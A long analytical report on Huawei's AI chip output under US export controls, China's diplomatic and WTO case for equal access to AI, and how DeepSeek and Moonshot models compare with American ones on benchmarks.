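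Chinese factories get around the limit by multipatterning. One method is to divide a pattern between two or more masks, print every second line, and then print the lines in between. Another is to print a line, coat both its sides with a thin film and remove the original, which leaves two finer lines. Both methods add steps that take machine time and can introduce defects, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip.

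Defects do most harm to large chips. If they fall at random, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of these chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The same calculation gives a yield of about 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Each chip uses two dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950 to improve the yield.

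SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes the Ascend 950. Industry insiders put the yield from SMIC's methods at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 26 per cent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90 per cent for TSMC. Even at 40 per cent, SMIC needs twice as many wafers as a normal factory to make the same number of working chips. Its best mass-production process also fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

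### Why memory is the bottleneck

Printing chips is not Huawei's main constraint this year. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 40 per cent of them work, one wafer yields enough for 28 Ascend 950s, at two dies each, and the roughly 1.07 million that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take a little over 3,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC plans a fivefold increase in its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Phone chips take up much of that capacity, but there should be room for more Ascends.

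The scarcer part is HBM. Its makers have to stack thin memory dies and connect them precisely, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce it in quantity in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 shows how much depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Type of memory | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, not HBM | CXMT |
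| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM | CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM | foreign, smuggled |

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei intends it for reading a user's prompt, when the chip processes many tokens at once and arithmetic speed matters most. It reserves the HBM for the 950DT, which is better at producing the answer one token at a time. Huawei would be unlikely to give a new chip so much less bandwidth than the old one if it could choose its memory freely, so the 950PR is fairly direct evidence that the memory controls have had an effect.

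Epoch AI compares output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and it projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This projection leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the Ascend 950PR. Each Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so adding the 950PRs to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM would bring the 2026 total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory, losing foreign HBM will hurt it less than one would expect from the 1 per cent projection, at least for work that suits those chips.

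### Linking 8,192 chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950s in one high-speed system, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and 8 pods. At full size, it has 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable 72-GPU system and, on paper, about 17 times the arithmetic speed of 72 Nvidia B300s.

How much of this speed is usable depends on the connections between the chips. In Nvidia's rack, every GPU can send data to any other at full speed, even when all the others are doing the same. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips. Data travelling between distant pods passes through several shared links, which can become congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbours. This is easier with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many specialised parts for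 each token. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well the full system performs.

The approach also uses more electricity. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of energy as Chinese ones, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply as an American one would have about 40 per cent of its computing power. China has plenty of electricity and can tolerate this, but the approach does not ease the chip shortage, since every SuperPoD uses thousands of chips.

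### Output, market share and data centres

Chinese suppliers have nevertheless taken over most of their home market. The market research firm TrendForce projects that their share will be nearly 80 per cent in 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Market share measures only sales within China, but Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that, with these sources included, China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power now and will have 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it from American-designed chips.

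DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips and runs it on them, according to Tom's Hardware. Alibaba's cloud business offered the model within hours, and Alibaba is expanding production of the AI chips it designs. Training is harder to move to domestic chips. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. The delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

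Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows roughly how much computing capacity domestic chips provide in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and its cost at $6.4 billion. That is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimated the power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimated the number of chips, partly from Huawei's sales. The power estimate is firmer than the chip estimate because satellite images don't show the chips.

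By this estimate, nearly all the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs. A teardown of that chip found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, probably contains a lot of Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after a new building with Ascend 950s opens.

### Slower progress or a protected market

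One reading of this record is that the controls have worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot close the gap with Nvidia and that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures support a weaker claim, since they imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 level. But Epoch AI agrees that the controls limit the number of chips through memory and the performance of each chip through lithography.

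The opposite reading is that US export controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they needed. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that domestic firms had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. This was premature, because Huawei's best chip still used foreign dies and memory. Sales of chipmaking tools are better evidence. Local suppliers' share of these sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the brokerage Bernstein. Chip shortages also push Chinese AI companies to use Huawei's chips and help find and fix faults in its software, as American companies long did for Nvidia.

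Both readings can be true, since a control can reduce China's output now and increase it in ten years. Neither low output nor a rising market share proves much by itself, because SMIC was behind TSMC before the controls and China had been pursuing self-sufficiency since 2014. Beijing also shields domestic chipmakers from foreign competition. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and the government has discouraged purchases from Nvidia.

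Comparing controlled tools with uncontrolled ones would help to show how much export controls have contributed to the growth of Chinese toolmakers. Huawei plans to get around its lithography limit by stacking processor dies, first in phone chips in 2026 and then in AI chips in 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the dies are still free to export, and Chinese companies are buying more of them abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026. If Chinese suppliers gain ground as fast in bonding as in the restricted categories, the controls are probably not the main cause of their growth, although fear of future controls could have a similar effect.

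Huawei's production in 2027 will be a more direct test, because by then it should have used up its foreign memory. A fall in output would support the case that the controls still limit the company. If output keeps rising, teardowns will be needed to find out whether the memory came from CXMT or from smugglers. In the longer run, the share of Chinese lithography machines in SMIC's advanced production lines will matter most. Local suppliers' one-quarter share covers all types of tools, and nobody has confirmed that a factory is using the best Chinese immersion machine in production.

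## China's claim to equal access to advanced AI

China's diplomats argue that the United States had no right to impose export controls on AI chips, and that every country should have equal access to AI. By equal access, China means three things. It wants to buy chips and chipmaking tools on the same terms as other countries, to be able to use foreign AI models, and to give every country an equal say in the rules for AI. Few governments object to an equal say, but fewer than half of the UN's members voted for China's 2021 resolution on access to technology.

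### What the official texts ask for

China took its demand for access to goods to the United Nations almost a year before the chip controls began. It drafted the General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The resolution builds on the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and recognises every country's "inalienable right" to participate as fully as possible in exchanging equipment, materials and scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. The phrase "inalienable right" comes from the nuclear treaty, where it applies to nuclear energy. China's draft extended it to technology in general, without mentioning AI. The Assembly also noted with concern that "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persisted.

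All of that is in the preamble. In the paragraphs containing its requests, the Assembly only urged members not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A country that had never promised to sell its technology therefore took on no new duty to do so, and in any case such resolutions are not binding.

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind its members. China opened a WTO dispute on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip rule, by requesting consultations with the United States. Its complaint relies mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country to give it to like goods bound for every other member. Article XI bans most export restrictions other than taxes, including restrictions applied through licences. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement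 on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) quotes China's charge that the United States "abuses its export control regime as a tool" to preserve its technological leadership. China counted about 2,800 items on the American control list, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements.

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in developing and governing AI. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, quotes its call for "respecting other countries' sovereignty, strictly abiding by their laws" and accepting their jurisdiction.

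In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI by consensus. Its official title refers to "capacity-building", which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI, although news reports such as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* presented it as a resolution about access. Governments can easily support capacity-building even if they would never agree to sell chips to a rival.

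At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Dawn also paraphrased him as saying that all countries and companies should have equal rights to use AI, and that an insufficient supply of AI chips was a bottleneck. The 13-point action plan that China released at the conference calls for a UN-centred system based on "respecting national sovereignty". In September, China and the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation officially declared that "all countries enjoy the equal right to AI development and adoption."

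A year later Xi spoke at the same conference. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports Xi as saying that no single nation should dominate AI. The official text says, more mildly, that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

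The demand for foreign models has the least support in these texts. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, came nearest to it in September 2026, when he told the Security Council that countries have the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to their needs and the market, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. "Services" would include models that users reach over the internet, and the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model had made access to such models a practical question. But a right to choose also helps Huawei, because it protects countries that Washington presses not to buy Chinese equipment. On 24 November, Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports, Fu spoke of the "legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes". A right to use technology is a more modest claim than the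 right to exchange it, which China wrote into the 2021 resolution.

### The argument in steps

No Chinese document sets the case out as a formal argument, but the demand for chips and models seems to depend on something like this:

1. Every country has a right to develop and use technology, including AI, for peaceful purposes.
2. No country can exercise that right fully without advanced chips, the machines that make them and the best models, and companies in a few countries control all of these.
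3. A government that blocks their sale to one country while allowing it to others violates that country's right, unless it has a genuine and narrow security reason.
4. The American controls restrict civilian buyers and aim to preserve a lead, so the security reason is not narrow.
5. The United States should therefore let China buy on the same terms as others.

The word "fully" in step 2 is important. Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's figure that Chinese models accounted for more than half of the tokens processed worldwide in February 2026, so the controls have not stopped China from developing AI or finding users for it. But they do make the most advanced work harder. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones, and that frontier training still depends largely on Nvidia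 chips in other countries. China can therefore claim that the controls put it at a disadvantage, but not that they shut it out.

### Whether a right to develop AI is a right to buy it

The American position is that rights to peaceful technology stop others from forbidding a country to develop it, but do not oblige anyone to supply it. On this view, China may build whatever AI it can, but nobody owes it the parts. In 2021 Britain, speaking also for France and the United States, said that none of the three weapons treaties recognises a right to technologies or sensitive materials. The statement, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*, concerned a companion resolution on science and disarmament.

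China can reply that the 2021 resolution recognises a right to take part in an exchange, which requires a willing supplier. This reply is weak because the same sentence makes the right subject to "relevant international obligations", and China cannot point to a weapons treaty that requires the sale of AI chips.

China has a better reply in the foreign direct product rule. The United States uses this rule to stop Chinese companies from buying chips that TSMC is willing to make. That goes beyond declining to sell its own goods, and it is interference even on the American understanding of the right. Chinese officials told a WTO meeting in November 2022 that the rule was "trespassing the sovereign rights of the members concerned" (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*).

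The United States argues that these factories run on American machines and software, and that a supplier may attach conditions to its technology. That is reasonable when the buyer knew the conditions when buying, but less convincing for the December 2024 extension to foreign machines that merely contain a chip made with American technology. China's complaint is also much weaker where the other government agrees with the restriction, as the Dutch government does on EUV machines. It is strongest where the United States blocks sales that an allied government would allow. The MATCH Act would make such cases more common.

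A right to develop AI does not give China a right to buy from Nvidia. But a duty to sell without discrimination could come from a treaty, since the United States accepted such a duty when it joined the GATT.

### Whether the security exception answers the WTO complaint

The United States agreed to consult with China but denied that the WTO could judge the matter. The American ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), repeated in a letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the talks that questions of national security are "not susceptible to review" by the WTO. Taiwan had cited its 26 per cent share of the world's semiconductor revenue in its request. Washington refused a similar request from Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine and because it considered Russia's claim of a trade interest unfounded.

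Little has happened in the case since. The US Trade Representative's page on it, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the case as pending and shows no document later than February 2023. China has amended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, after the new limits on memory and chipmaking machines, but has not asked for a panel to rule on it.

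Jaffe describes the merits of China's claim as a "surprisingly close call". The chip rules explicitly treat China worse than most other destinations, and China could challenge the rules themselves without identifying a sale they had blocked. The presumption of denial helps China's case because it makes refusal the normal outcome. But no WTO panel has found that a security export control broke Article I, and Western countries have run joint control systems since 1949.

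That year Czechoslovakia brought the first dispute of this kind, challenging American licensing of exports to Eastern Europe. It lost by 17 votes to 1, casting the only vote in its favor. Several members argued that the security exception overrode the question of whether the United States had discriminated. The chairman had the members vote on that basis, so they did not decide that question.

The exception, Article XXI, allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". It lists the circumstances in which this applies, two of which could cover chips: trade carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each country judges for itself whether it meets these conditions.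 If so, the exception defeats China's complaint, but it would also defeat a complaint about any other trade restriction for which a country invoked security.

WTO panels have not accepted this reading:

| Ruling | Measure | What the panel decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Russia's limits on transit from Ukraine | A country largely judges its own security interests, in good faith, but the panel decides whether there is an emergency. There was one, so Russia won. |
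| 2020 | Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute piracy of a Qatari broadcaster's content | There was an emergency, but no plausible link between it and the refusal to prosecute. |
| 2022 | American tariffs on steel and aluminium | The United States had not acted in an emergency, so the exception did not apply. |

The steel ruling came only days before China filed its complaint, and the United States rejected it.

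By this standard, Washington would have trouble showing an emergency with China. Relations are bad, but the two countries trade heavily, and in 2026 Trump visited Beijing and Xi visited Washington. The clause on military supply fits chips better, but how it applies to goods with both civilian and military uses is unsettled. In 1949 Czechoslovakia argued that a "military establishment" means the armed forces and not everything that adds to a country's war potential. On that reading, a sale of H100s to an online retailer is outside the exception. The United States would reply that military-civil fusion makes the retailer an indirect supplier.

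The American government has made its own defence harder. The export control law lists technological leadership as an aim, and China quotes it in the complaint. The January 2026 rule allows sales of the H200 to China on condition that China gets no more than half as many as American customers do. A panel could well ask why a chip that threatens American security in large numbers is acceptable at half the American volume. The government could answer that the danger comes from China's total computing power, which the cap is meant to limit. A panel might accept that answer, but it would then be accepting the leadership argument that China objects to.

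China has reasons not to press for a ruling. In the Russian case it asked the panel to prevent abuse of the exception, but it also accepted that a member has "sole discretion" over its own security interests, and it has its own export controls to defend. Winning might also achieve little. The WTO's Appellate Body no longer functions because the United States has refused to restore it, so a country that loses before a panel can file an appeal that cannot be heard. This would let the United States escape sanctions over its chip controls, as James Bacchus, an American former member of the body, argued in 2022 that it would over steel tariffs.

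### Whether dual-use goods are different

A practical question about goods with both civilian and military uses underlies the legal one. The United States argues that AI chips differ from steel or wheat because they can switch from harmless to dangerous work within an hour. China replies that this argument "overstretches" security, in Xi's word. Czechoslovakia made the same objection in 1949, warning that "practically everything" might count as an element of war potential. Armies also use trucks, fuel and antibiotics, so a rule that lets a country withhold anything of military value would cover almost all goods.

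The reply succeeds against the broadest version of the American argument, but the case for a general ban is stronger for some goods than for others. CSET found that sellers largely cannot keep chips from the military while supplying everyone else, which strengthens the case for banning them. The small size of the army's known chip orders weakens that case, because a national ban is much better at stopping an internet company from assembling 50,000 chips than at stopping a military laboratory from getting 50.

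The controls therefore fall most heavily on large civilian buyers, and the security case has to depend on what those buyers' systems could do. A model trained by a commercial company might find weaknesses in other countries' networks or help someone build a weapon, a danger BIS added to its reasons for the controls in December 2024. If that danger is real, China's distinction between civilian and military use matters much less, because the civilian model is itself the risk. But the United States would then have to say openly that it is deliberately holding back Chinese civilian AI, although much of its official case has been about keeping chips from the Chinese military.

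China's preferred solution, in the 2021 resolution, is to replace national controls with "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". No such agreement covers AI chips. The United States could object that a universal agreement would need the consent of the countries it is meant to restrain.

China also limits access to foreign models itself, which further complicates its claim. Wang describes China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require providers to "adhere to core socialist values" and to keep out content that might incite subversion or damage the country's image. Under these rules, an American company could not offer its ordinary model to the Chinese public even if the US government allowed it. The right China claims therefore belongs to the state and the companies it approves, and it would not give a user in Shanghai the same model that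 a user in Singapore has.

### The demand for a say in the rules

The idea of an equal say in the rules for AI is widely popular, perhaps because it would not give China any chips. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported it at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, saying that no small group of governments or firms could run AI for everyone else and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Berker, 2026).

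The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and was the first UN meeting on the subject open to all member states. Participants sent in more than 1,500 submissions beforehand. Most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to building capacity. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in poorer countries, and said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a training network. In Shanghai he promised detailed recommendations for the fund. The Dialogue can't compel anyone to act. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November Guterres was still asking governments to use the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and ways to verify risks.

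China has meanwhile set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The reported founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Alongside the launch, Xi offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, an average of fewer than ten a year for each country if they are spread over more than a hundred. He also offered an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries and cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union.

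Graylin and colleagues suggest that WAICO may be a rival to the UN, meant to establish Chinese standards and create dependence on Chinese technology before the Geneva process produces anything binding. Or it may complement the UN's work, since its programme of training, data and computing power closely matches that of the proposed UN fund. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO as a rival but that the substance of the organisation is complementary, and recommends that Western countries take part as observers. WAICO's first programme of work should help to settle the question. If it produces technical standards that members have to adopt, the suspicion that it is a rival will look justified, but a programme of courses and shared data centres would be hard to object to.

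Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would not accept centralised international control of AI. China argues that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries need more representation there. But Wang points out that China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and that it refused to endorse a 2024 blueprint for military AI that dozens of countries supported. In early 2026, neither China nor the United States joined another declaration on military AI.

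### How other developing countries have responded

China presents its claim as made on behalf of the whole developing world, but developing countries were divided in 2021 over the resolution on peaceful uses. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cuba. The resolution passed in committee by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. The UN General Assembly then adopted it by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so about 40 per cent of the UN's members voted for it.

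Delegates' explanations of their votes are more useful than the totals. Viet Nam and Singapore both voted yes, but for nearly opposite reasons. Viet Nam believes all states have a right to technology transfers for peaceful purposes, which is China's claim in full. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55* (2021) calls the resolution "compatible with existing international arrangements for non-proliferation" and supports a "robust global export control regime" that does not hamper legitimate trade. Brazil agreed that the right to technology is inalienable but abstained, partly because the sponsors had not taken up other countries' proposals to balance the text. India, Mexico, Chile, Argentina and the Philippines also abstained. Many of these governments wanted both access to technology and controls on weapons, and did not want to choose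 between them.

China's more recent efforts have focused on practical help and had better results. It set up a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN. The group has brought nearly 200 representatives of member states to workshops in China. More than 50 countries and international organisations attended the group's meeting in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*.

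WAICO's membership shows less of a shift. Of ten founders that Graylin names, seven had sponsored the 2021 resolution (Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela) and Indonesia had voted for it. Brazil, which abstained in 2021, is the notable gain. India and the Philippines also abstained, but they have signed Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI supply chains that began in late 2025. The United States is also competing for the same countries with a plan to expand AI exports to allies and a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to promote American models abroad.

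China's problem also differs from that of most developing countries, which are generally allowed to buy Nvidia's best chips but cannot afford them. Chinese companies have the money but are barred from buying. A rule against discrimination would therefore help Alibaba far more than it would help poor countries, which need something like the UN fund. Their interests came closest to China's in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule capped how many chips most developing countries could import. Washington dropped the rule four months later, which removed a grievance that China could have shared with them.

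### What Chinese contacts ask for in private

At the July 2026 conference, Graylin also heard what Chinese contacts wanted from the United States, and ranked their requests by how often and how strongly they made them. The contacts said export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance.

The most frequent request was for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against listings they consider unjustified, and the contacts described removal as an easy way for Washington to signal good faith. The next most frequent request was for access to TSMC, which they thought more achievable than access to EUV machines. They expected China to have a usable EUV machine of its own in about five years. They also proposed joint investment in AI infrastructure, in the United States and in developing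 countries, under a new name that would recall neither China's Belt and Road programme nor the Marshall Plan. After that, they suggested that Beijing could offer to press Chinese exporters to moderate the price competition that alarms companies abroad.

The contacts want exceptions for particular companies and the services of one factory, not equal access or an equal say in the rules. Their requests come from one analyst's conversations, which probably reflected companies' interests to a large degree, so they are not a record of what the Chinese government would say in a negotiation. But they suggest which restrictions hurt most. The contacts did not even ask for an end to Huawei's listing, which the company has privately accepted as permanent.

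Of the two leading requests, access to TSMC would be a much larger concession by the United States than removing Alibaba from a US list. Removal would not let Alibaba buy Nvidia's best chips, because the performance limits apply to every buyer in China, listed or not. It would mostly restore the company's reputation and its dealings with American partners, and Washington could reverse it. With access to TSMC, Chinese designers could have their chips made on processes far ahead of SMIC's, with normal yields. The lithography controls would lose much of their effect, although Chinese companies would still need memory. Access would also require the agreement of Taiwan, which has put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list.

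Graylin calls the sceptical view of these offers, that Beijing would give up little and Washington a lot, "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He proposes removing a few less sensitive companies from the lists as a conditional trial. That is sensible for the lists, where a failed trial would do limited damage. A similar trial of access to TSMC would not be sensible, because a chip design that has gone into production there cannot be taken back once the trial ends.

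## DeepSeek, Kimi and the effect of scarce chips on Chinese AI

In December 2024, two years after the first American chip rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that it judged comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek said training cost $5.576 million. The company's success briefly reduced the value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and critics of the controls have cited it ever since.

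### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, so training took about 57 days. It priced each chip-hour at $2, for a total of about $5.58 million. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took more than 95 per cent of the chip-hours.

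DeepSeek's reported training figures for V3 are plausible. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak 16-bit speed. Good engineers can achieve that, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the reported time without hidden chips.

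The sum covers only the final training run and, DeepSeek states, excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also does not include the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that helped to teach V3. The $2 per chip per hour is an assumed rental price. At that rate, renting 2,048 chips for a whole year would cost about $36 million, excluding staff.

The H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed, so V3 is good evidence that the 2022 limit on link speed did little to stop Chinese companies from training large models. V3 doesn't show what they could do under the later limits on arithmetic speed.

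### How DeepSeek saved computation

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its main layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and a scoring step picks eight of them for each token. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would take 18 times as much computation. These models can fail when a few experts receive most of the tokens and the chips holding the others sit idle. DeepSeek prevents this by adding a correction to each expert's score and lowering that correction slightly after any training step in which the expert was overloaded.

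DeepSeek also compresses the model's working memory. To write each new token, a language model consults two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and it normally keeps them all. DeepSeek stores one short vector, c, in their place:

c = A × h

keys = B × c and values = C × c

Here h is the model's internal description of a token, and A, B and C are grids of numbers learned in training. The chip needs to store only c and a small record of the token's position. This shrinks the stored data by up to 93.3 per cent, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the same memory can hold up to about 15 times as much conversation. The saving matters mostly when the model is answering users.

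The third saving came from doing much of the training with 8-bit numbers. These take half the memory of 16-bit numbers, and the H800 multiplies them twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up over a long run, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for some steps. The company says V3 was the first to show that 8-bit training works on a model that large.

Mixture of experts, compressed memory and 8-bit training save resources on any chip. The H800's slow links had more effect on how DeepSeek divided the work among chips. One common method splits individual multiplications across several chips, which constantly exchange results over NVLink, the connection Nvidia had slowed. DeepSeek reduced the model's memory use enough to avoid this method. It also wrote a schedule that lets chips calculate while they send data, which hides nearly all the delay.

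Much of that delay, however, arose between servers, where data travels over a separate network at 50 gigabytes a second in each direction, about a quarter of the H800's NVLink speed. An H100 cluster on the same network would have the same problem. The H800's slower NVLink therefore explains why DeepSeek avoided splitting multiplications, but only part of the scheduling work and almost none of the other savings.

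### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed in April 2026, with 1.6 trillion parameters. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the first open-weight model to approach 3 trillion parameters, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that one commentator now puts the gap at weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* treats Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months.

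These estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put it only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's results show why:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
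| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro nearly matches the American models on well-known public tests but falls well behind on the two tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

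The estimated lag also depends on how models are matched. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with older closed ones from January to May 2026. The average lag was four months if the open model only had to be statistically indistinguishable from the closed one, and six months if it had to score higher.

A lag can also grow because time passes. The researcher Sebastian Raschka found that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights became public, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. By 3 December the figure was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Raschka used a fixed set of tests, on which K3.1 Pro scores 337 and the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. A newer index from the same testing company adds tests such as how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware reports that K3.1 Pro scores 47 on this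 index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

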